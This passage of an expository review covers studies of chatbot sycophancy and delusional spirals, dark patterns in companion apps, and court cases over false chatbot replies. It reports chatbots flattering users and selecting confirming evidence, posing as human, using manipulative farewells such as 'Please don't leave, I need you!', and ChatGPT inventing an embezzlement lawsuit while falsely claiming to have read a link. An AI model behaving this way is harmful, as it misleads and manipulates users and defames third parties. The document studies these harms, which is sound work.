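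Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but not the people the user talks to. That may be too harsh, because the measure does not distinguish a friend who has been misled from one who has learned less. A suspicious user who is still undecided has little truth to pass on, but isn't spreading a delusion either. When the bot was also limited to true facts, Konigsberg found no reliable loss to the friend.

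### What the simulation leaves out

Real users can stop before they spiral. After ten confirmations in a row, the simulated user is 98.3% sure, which does not yet count as a spiral. Real users also seldom start out undecided about an outlandish idea. Someone who initially gives the false answer a 1% chance needs 23 net confirmations to reach 99%, compared with 12 for someone who starts undecided.

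Users can also consult other people or chatbots. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticises existing models of delusional spirals for assuming that only the chatbot influences the user. It examines whether a few well-informed people with many contacts could stop false beliefs from spreading. Brooks's delusion ended after he consulted Gemini, an outside influence that Chandra's simulation does not include.

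Real people also don't follow Bayes' rule. According to Konigsberg, Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist being misled. This is plausible for the suspicious user, who does calculations nobody does in a conversation, but less convincing for the trusting user, who takes every reply at face value. A stubborn person who ignores chatbots is less rational than the trusting user but harder to mislead.

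Other omissions make the simulation too optimistic. Its bot flatters at a fixed rate, but the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models became more sycophantic as users sounded more certain. Among messages that weren't questions, sycophancy was lowest for plain statements, higher for those starting "I believe", and highest for those starting "I am convinced". A real chatbot may therefore flatter most when the user is already close to a spiral. *Teacher Knows It Best* also describes an extension by Gallacher in which a satisfied user makes the bot more sycophantic, which speeds up the spiral.

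Real chatbots also do more than select facts. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 36.3% of the chatbots' messages restated what the user had said, often in grander terms, and 3.6% claimed that other people admired the user. The simulated bot also has no memory of its own claims, whereas Mehta and colleagues estimated that, in about a quarter of a chatbot's replies, its earlier delusional messages multiplied the odds of another by more than seven.

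A mathematical follow-up, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), objects that Chandra's and Gallacher's studies explain the shift into delusion with heuristic arguments and case studies. It proposes a more general theory of when beliefs become stuck. But even a more rigorous theory would need measurements of how real people update their beliefs, which the simulation lacks. The simulation's percentages describe only simulated conversations and are not estimates of how many ChatGPT users will become delusional.

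### An experiment with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths consider a chatbot that answers with examples of whatever the user believes. The user starts with some evidence, d₀, and assigns each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user then picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with new data from the real world, which would gradually move the user toward the truth. The sycophantic chatbot instead replies with data drawn from p(d | h*), the examples expected if h* were true, and the user mistakes these for independent evidence.

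They prove that this leaves the average belief unchanged, while each individual grows more certain. For example, suppose 100 people each think there is a 70% chance that a company is failing because of its prices and a 30% chance that it is failing because of its advertising. After long conversations with such a chatbot, about 70 would be sure the cause was prices and about 30 would be sure it was advertising. These numbers would be the same whichever explanation was correct, because the chatbot added no information.

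To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think of something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by 2". Participants told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another sequence. They made three guesses in all.

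The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that chose sequences in different ways. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the true rule. A third chatbot took random even numbers from a list, and a fourth had no instructions about how to choose.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
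|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot produced about the same results as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by an average of 15.8 points with the disconfirming one. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they learned that their first guess was wrong.

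The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with the confirming chatbot (8.4%) than with the disconfirming one (14.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The large gap between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences came from an exploratory comparison. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. Dropouts probably don't explain the whole gap, because the random group's success rate would still have been about 25% if 16% had left and none of them would have found the rule.

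Disconfirming examples may have helped less than random ones because an example that rules out one wrong guess can still fit another. For instance, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but not "increases by equal steps". This matters for chatbot design because a chatbot that contradicts everything the user says also chooses its evidence based on the user's opinion.

The experiment also does not establish that the ordinary chatbot was trying to please anyone. It may have reasonably interpreted a guess as a request for examples. The researchers told a fifth chatbot to make people feel intelligent but did not tell it how to choose sequences. Its discovery rate was 11.8%, about twice that of the ordinary chatbot. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that praise by itself stopped people from finding the rule. The confirming chatbot withheld evidence that would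 have surprised them.

Participants earned $1.10 for a task of about five minutes and had little reason to care about the answer. In Wason's original version, people proposed their own sequences and learned whether each one fitted the rule. In this study the chatbot supplied all the evidence, and no group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better alone.

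### Evidence that agreeable advice can still help

A larger experiment did include people who decided without AI, and its results were more favourable to chatbots. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market or dividing money with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then made a final choice, either after talking to a chatbot or straight away.

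The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leanings than people who did not, and the two sides' choices moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with correct answers, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

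Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. When they made it more sycophantic, people moved less towards the other side, so the flattery had an effect. But even this version did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that users don't want unlimited flattery.

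This is good evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice usually makes decisions worse. It is weaker evidence about delusional spirals, because each conversation concerned one short task and people had no story from earlier weeks to build on. An average improvement can also hide serious harm to a minority. In Chandra's simulation, trusting users all begin undecided. A truthful bot that always flatters would eventually lead about 85% of them to the right answer and make the other 15% almost certain of the wrong one.

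The chatbots also had different ways to help in the two experiments. In the number puzzle, the chatbot could help only by choosing an informative sequence, whereas a chatbot discussing the stock market can mention something the user had not considered, even in a reply that mostly agrees.

### Why fact-checking misses selective answers

If the simulation is roughly right, limiting a chatbot to true statements would cut spirals from about 50% to 15% of conversations for trusting users facing constant flattery. Checking each of its statements for truth cannot prevent the remaining spirals, because those statements are already true. The confirming chatbot in the number puzzle would also have passed such a check, because all its sequences obeyed the rule.

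In the simulation, having the bot report both facts each time remedies the problem. It then has nothing to select, and no more than about 1% of trusting users would ever become 99% sure of the false answer. Real questions have far more than two relevant facts, so any readable answer must leave some out. But a developer can require that the choice of facts not depend on the opinion the user has expressed.

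Developers could test this without deciding whether the remedy works. They could ask a model the same question twice, once as a user who thinks it works and once as a user who thinks it doesn't, and compare which facts each reply includes. Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar when they sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 54 other models. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment, and sycophancy did not clearly increase in newer models.

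Such a test could also have revealed the toxin that was missing from Mara's conversation about rice, because a reply to someone worried about reheated rice would probably have mentioned it.

### Whether warnings make people suspicious enough

Chandra and colleagues suggest that awareness campaigns could reduce spirals without eliminating them. But the suspicious user in the simulation works out how much to discount each reply, and a real person who reads a warning may not. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of warnings on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each person discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to take their side, as in Cheng's earlier live-chat experiment.

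One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the chat stating that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot was AI and might agree with users and validate them "even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no measurable effect. Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The warning without the extra sentence lowered people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a drop of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. So the warnings may have had a small benefit that the study could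 not detect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted the warning in general but doubted that it applied to them. People who were warned also felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot, and that feeling may be what influences them.

A more specific warning worked better against a different kind of influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy on behalf of a campaign. Without a label, the chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label, the shift was 13.1 points, even though 97.8% of people in that group remembered seeing the label. Almost everyone in the group without a label also knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information.

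A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. The experiment does not show which part of the disclosure mattered, or whether people rejected weak arguments more than strong ones. But it suggests that people can discount a chatbot's arguments when they know which side it will argue for.

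A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with whatever the user has just said, often without a written instruction to flatter that a company could disclose. An interface could instead show how the chatbot would have answered the same question if the user had expressed the opposite opinion. This would show people direct evidence of flattery in their own conversation and the facts the first answer left out. Researchers could compare this interface with a general warning by measuring whether people change their minds when they are wrong and keep their views when they are right.

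## Chatbot designs that exploit trust and attachment

People can also form false beliefs about the chatbot itself, such as that it cares about them, is conscious, holds a professional licence or will be hurt if they leave. A company can profit from these beliefs because people tend to spend longer with a chatbot they regard as a friend.

The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks on websites. One example is "confirm-shaming", in which the button for declining an offer has a label such as "No, I like paying full price". Every visitor sees the same button, so an inspector can take a screenshot of it. A chatbot can apply similar pressure in a sentence that it generates for one user and that possibly nobody at the company has read. It can also change its approach if that user resists.

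### How readily chatbots act as friends

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Two of these concern what users believe about the system: fostering a sense of friendship, called "user retention" in the paper, and presenting the chatbot as a person. The other four are favouring the developer's own products, sycophancy, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it. The researchers collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models, then had three of those models grade all the replies. The table gives results for six of the 14 models.

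| Model | Fosters friendship | Presents itself as a person | Average of all six patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 13% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 33% | 55% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 76% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 60% | 61% |

The friendship figures are high partly because the users in the prompts ask for friendship. One has had a bad day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend right now". The graders were told to judge whether the reply fostered a sense of friendship, but not whether it misrepresented what the chatbot was, so a kind and honest reply could count as a dark pattern. The figures for how often a chatbot presented itself as a person are better evidence of misleading behaviour. GPT-4 and Mixtral fostered friendship equally often, but Mixtral presented itself as a person about six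 times as often, so a model can be friendly without pretending to be human.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. It scored each model from 1 to 10 on how far its replies sought a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion or claiming lived experiences. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year.

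### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to keep the user talking.

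They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. These five apps averaged 37.4%. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

To measure the effect on real people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Participants then sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

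| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
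| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The most effective reply kept people chatting mainly by making them curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied. In 75.4% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8% they were polite about it. One person reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." Many of the extra messages were therefore attempts to end the conversation.

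The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of emotional pressure, because an ordinary goodbye closes a conversation and the other replies invite an answer. People had to write back to find out what the "one more thing" was, and a harmless question might also have delayed their leaving. The experiment did not measure whether anyone believed that Jessie needed them. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so its effect does not seem to depend on attachment.

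The most effective tactic may not drive customers away. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of these exchanges and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I need you" and 74 after the pretended grab. It was only 43 after "one more thing", although people recognised that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one.

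### Whether users notice, and whom they blame

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30. Each person read 11 short scenarios, most adapted from real incidents, and compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one. The researchers did not tell participants in advance that one reply was manipulative.

Most of the 34 participants noticed the blatant cases. Thirty-one objected to unrequested product recommendations, and 29 objected to a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed counsellor. Only 17 noticed the excessive flattery when a chatbot guessed that the user's IQ was in the top 1–2%. One participant, who knew little about AI, said she would have believed it.

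The paper reports that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that they recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average (68%). These rates do not match, and the higher one may include cases where participants recognised a pattern only after the interviewer had explained it. In 57 of the 310 cases, participants still preferred the manipulative reply, often because they found it comforting, convenient or fun.

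Participants blamed different parties depending on the scenario. When a chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed counsellor, 22 people named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot gave academic references that it had probably invented, 13 named the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. In the flattery scenario, 6 named the user, and one participant said that users "just blindly trust" the model. People may have seen the false licence as a design decision and the invented references as a malfunction, while flattery seems to work only if the user is willing to believe it.

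These were opinions about imagined cases, and someone who had followed the false counsellor's advice might judge differently. The opinions also show how a disclaimer can help a company without helping its users. One participant thought a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area", even though the counsellor's licence would still have been false.

Character.AI users write the characters that other people talk to, so a character's creator may also be at fault. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found that people discussing unwanted replies on Reddit did not clearly agree on whether the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting was responsible.

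### When playing along turns into belief

Defenders of companion apps often argue that users want warmth and know they are talking to a machine. Kieserman and colleagues provide some support for this. They analysed 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts, and found that many people used Character.AI for romantic role-play or to create stories. People can enjoy these uses, as they enjoy romance novels, without believing that a character loves them.

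This defence also complicates the farewell study. On three of the apps, De Freitas and colleagues chose popular characters at random, so some of the clinging replies may have fitted the character. But the user in their test said they were leaving the app itself, with messages such as "I think I'll log off now". A reply that ignores this uses the story to influence what someone does outside it.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, report that teenagers who knew their chatbot companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. These feelings are not in themselves false beliefs, since people also grieve for characters in novels.

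Kirk and colleagues tested whether beliefs change too. They made five versions of the model Llama 3.1 70B by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal, with replies that avoided a relationship with the user, to very friendly, with replies that encouraged one. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

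After the month, people who had used the friendlier versions rated AI as seeming 11 points more conscious on a 100-point scale. Their belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings was also 5 points stronger, although most participants still thought it was not conscious. In a separate trial in which 1,506 people had a single conversation, the friendlier versions had made no significant difference to that belief a month later.

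Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, but a warmer tone is poor evidence that one is. In the trial, beliefs changed slightly among people who knew they were talking to an AI. The trial did not examine people who use chatbots for fiction, who may be better at separating the story from what they believe.

The user's own wishes also matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games every day. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But people who wanted social connection attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and people who attributed more human qualities to it reported larger effects on their interactions with other people.

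### Whether a dark pattern requires intent

Legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz, whom Shi and colleagues quote, define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users" or manipulate them. A confirm-shaming button is deliberate in this sense, since someone has to write its label. But a chatbot's flattery can result from training on users' approval without anyone deciding that the model should flatter, as apparently happened with GPT-4o. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative farewells came from developers' instructions or from training, and whether the designers knew about them.

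Shi and colleagues prefer to judge manipulation by its effects, and their definition covers it "whether intentional or emergent". A user who stays up late to comfort a chatbot loses sleep whether or not the company intended it. Effects are also easier for outsiders to establish than intent, since they can rarely read a company's internal messages. A rule that required intent would also give companies a reason not to investigate what their models do.

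DarkBench shows how hard it is to infer intent from behaviour. Its abstract says that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. GPT-4o favoured its developer's products in 63% of replies and Mistral 7B in 1%, but this difference could come from deliberate training or from what happened to be in the training data.

One argument for requiring intent is that a definition of dark patterns based only on effects would cover too much. A kind reply to a lonely person may lengthen the conversation and also do that person good. To call the reply a dark pattern, a critic has to show that it worked against the user's interests, which is difficult when the user recognises the flattery and still prefers it. The term also implies blame, and an engineer who accidentally made a model clingy while trying to make it helpful deserves less blame than one who instructed it to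 beg users to stay.

Judging a design by what the company knew is a middle position between judging it by its effect and judging it by the company's intent. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion chatbot and keeps the one with longer conversations, which pleads with users when they leave. Nobody wrote the pleas, but the company chose what to measure and could have read some of the farewells. If it learns why people are staying and keeps that version anyway, the pattern is now deliberate. By this standard, OpenAI's flattering update was not a dark pattern at release, but would have become one if OpenAI had knowingly kept the flattery to hold users' attention.

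Companies can also be slow to notice problems because they measure only users' early reactions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Over the same period, they became sadder when conversations ended. A developer that trains a chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore favour friendliness that people come to enjoy less but find harder to give up.

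### Reminders and other remedies

Laws in New York and California require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, recommends making clear that a chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care. It found that among people who used chatbots for companionship, those who disclosed more to the chatbots had lower well-being, though this may be because unhappy people have more to disclose.

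Reminders may have as little effect as the "not human" banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, because they repeat what people already know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label later said they remembered one.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They warn that reminders could make isolated people feel more alone. Reminders could also strengthen attachment, since people often confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them. The most serious concern is suicide, since one young person who died had written of wanting to join a chatbot in its reality. The researchers did not test these effects and call for studies of when reminders help and when to pause them.

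*CompanionSim* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of a milder side effect. People in the United States rated simulated chatbots as less likable and trusted their competence less when the chatbots mentioned being AI. A regulator might welcome the lower trust, but a company that wants to be liked has a reason to make its reminders easy to ignore.

A reminder that addresses the specific false belief might be more useful than "This is an AI." When someone hesitates to leave, the app could display a message that closing it will not hurt the chatbot. Researchers could compare the two reminders by measuring how soon people leave and how they feel afterwards.

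Developers can also change how the chatbot behaves. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants found the colder versions as helpful as the friendlier ones, and a month with a friendlier version did not improve their emotional or social health. But the friendlier versions slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

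These averages come from the general public and could hide losses for lonely people. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that removing warmth for everyone would deprive isolated users of support and drive some of them to less regulated chatbots. They propose that systems adjust to signs of trouble in the conversation, such as growing dependence or distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Their proposal is untested, and it relies on software to distinguish dependence from ordinary enthusiasm.

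A simpler change would be to alter only how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Flourish answered 200 goodbyes without trying to keep the user talking, so an app can offer emotional support and still let people leave. Other apps could do the same without making the rest of the conversation less warm, and this would avoid most of the harm that Xu, Ji and colleagues fear.

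## Court disputes over who answers for a false or harmful reply

A company may have to defend a misleading chatbot or search feature in court. The judge must decide what a user could reasonably have believed, and that decision often determines who pays. Courts have reached different conclusions in cases involving an airline passenger, a journalist and people searching the web. Other cases, including one about a teenager who confided in ChatGPT, are still in progress.

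### The airline that disowned its chatbot's answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, where the airline said it did not accept claims after the trip.

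Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for the discount within a week. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link, and the airline did not pay. Moffatt took the claim to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) treated it as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a case, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

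Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

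The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the other page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no professional duty to check the chatbot's answer, unlike the lawyers whom courts punished for citing invented cases.

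The unread page still mattered by the counterfactual test, since Moffatt would probably not have held the false belief after reading it. Rivers's ruling shows how a user can contribute to a false belief without being at fault for it. The ruling also fits how people behave, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources never opened a link.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The airline lost partly because it brought little evidence. It claimed that its contract terms protected it but did not produce them, so the ruling leaves open whether a clearly worded term would have changed the result. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been a language model, although Rivers thought it made no difference whether a false statement came from a chatbot or an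 ordinary web page. In his commentary on the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) describes it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools.

### The journalist who kept asking

Mark Walters hosts US radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023, his friend Frederick Riehl, who edited a news site on the same subject, asked ChatGPT about a new lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board. Walters was not a party to the case.

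OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) is one side's argument, but its description of the conversation cites the chat logs and Riehl's testimony. In that account, Riehl first pasted in parts of the legal complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat and entered only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents.

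Riehl sent the link again. This time ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document, and it described an invented lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement. When he sent the link once more and asked whether ChatGPT could read it, ChatGPT answered yes and named Walters as the defendant. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT generated one.

Riehl had the real complaint and knew that Walters had never been the treasurer. He looked for news of the accusation, found none, and then found that the case number ChatGPT had given belonged to an unrelated case. The head of the foundation told him that the story was invented. Riehl established that the accusation was false in about an hour and a half and never published it. But he testified that at one point he had suspected, wrongly, that ChatGPT might have found a different lawsuit against Walters in non-public files.

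Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT's "probabilistic" output can never count as a statement of fact. It also called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" whose users are responsible for the text. The court let the case continue in January 2024.

OpenAI then asked the court to decide the case without a trial. It cited its terms of use and a notice below the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Walters replied that people use a research tool to learn facts, and that a jury should decide how they would understand its output, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

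Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the three grounds:

- **Meaning.** Georgia law asks whether a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about the person. Cason considered a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings, knew that ChatGPT had no internet access and had other information about the lawsuit.
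- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.
- **Damage.** Walters admitted that the reply had done no harm.

Walters had also argued that it was negligent to release a product known to generate false statements. Cason rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every one of them, however careful it had been. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman sees a drawback in measuring care by industry practice. He writes that OpenAI is large enough to set that standard itself and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

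Each ground was enough to defeat the claim. The case therefore does not show that OpenAI would have lost without its disclaimers, and it is little help in predicting how a court would rule if a reader believed an accusation and acted on it.

### Why the passenger won and the radio host lost

The two outcomes are compatible because the claims depended on different facts about the reader. Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable and had cost money. Walters had to show that a reader could take ChatGPT's words as fact. Moffatt believed the chatbot and paid for two full-price tickets, while Riehl distrusted ChatGPT's answer, checked it and did nothing to harm Walters.

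Both cases could have gone the other way with different readers. If an Air Canada employee who knew the refund policy had bought the same tickets after reading the same reply, they could hardly have claimed to rely on it. If a sponsor who knew nothing about the lawsuit had read ChatGPT's accusation against Walters and then cancelled a contract, Walters would have had a much better argument about what the reply meant and the damage it did. OpenAI could still have won by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

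Air Canada wrote the policy that its chatbot misstated, so it could have tested the chatbot's answers against that policy, whereas OpenAI could not check in advance everything ChatGPT might say about every person. Neither court based its ruling on this difference, but it gives customers good reason to expect more accuracy from an airline describing its own refunds than from a general chatbot describing someone else's lawsuit.

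Part of the contrast comes from the evidence the parties offered. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and the airline had offered little to suggest otherwise. Cason had an expert's report on OpenAI's precautions, and Walters offered nothing to rebut it. Either case might have been closer if the losing party had been better prepared.

### False accusations in search summaries

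Riehl chose to open ChatGPT and had used it for months, but people may see an AI Overview without choosing to, and they may know nothing about the company it names. A Munich court considered this situation in May 2026, in a case brought by two German publishers, Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond.

Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to the publishers' names. Google's AI Overview answered "Yes" and described the company as "known for dubious business practices", according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. It also listed supposed signs of fraud, such as subscription traps. The court found that nobody had accused these publishers of misconduct and that the Overview had confused them with other companies.

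The publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still returned much the same answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The Munich court held Google directly liable, reasoning that the AI Overview had combined material from several websites into a structure that none of them had, and so gave its own answer instead of a list of results.

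Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reports that the judges rejected this defence. They considered the Overview a complete statement, understandable by itself, and found that it gave no sign that its content was unreliable. Like Rivers, they did not expect the reader to correct the company's statement by opening another page. Many readers would not have opened one, since people click on fewer results when an Overview appears.

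The user contributed unusually little to this false belief, because Google both suggested the leading word and wrote the answer. The publishers asked the court to order Google to stop making the claims, whereas Walters sought money for a reply that one person had seen and rejected.

The order carries fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. It is a temporary injunction (UTS, 2026), and Google said it would appeal.

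Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports the company's allegation that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the state had sued it over deceptive sales practices. The state had never done so. If Wolf River can prove that customers cancelled for this reason, it will have readers who believed the statement and acted on it, which Walters lacked. It would still have to show that Google was at fault.

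### Who was at fault in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in spring 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from people close to him when he described his difficulties, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a November 2025 filing in which the company said Adam had reported that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. Those earlier thoughts are relevant evidence, but they do not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death, and the fact that the conversations took place does not prove that it did.

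The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI sees this as evidence of repeated efforts to protect him. It could also support the family's case, because a system that detected the danger so often had many chances to respond differently. Settling the matter would also require the replies in between, since chatbots can respond inconsistently to people in crisis, as they did in Moore and colleagues' chat logs.

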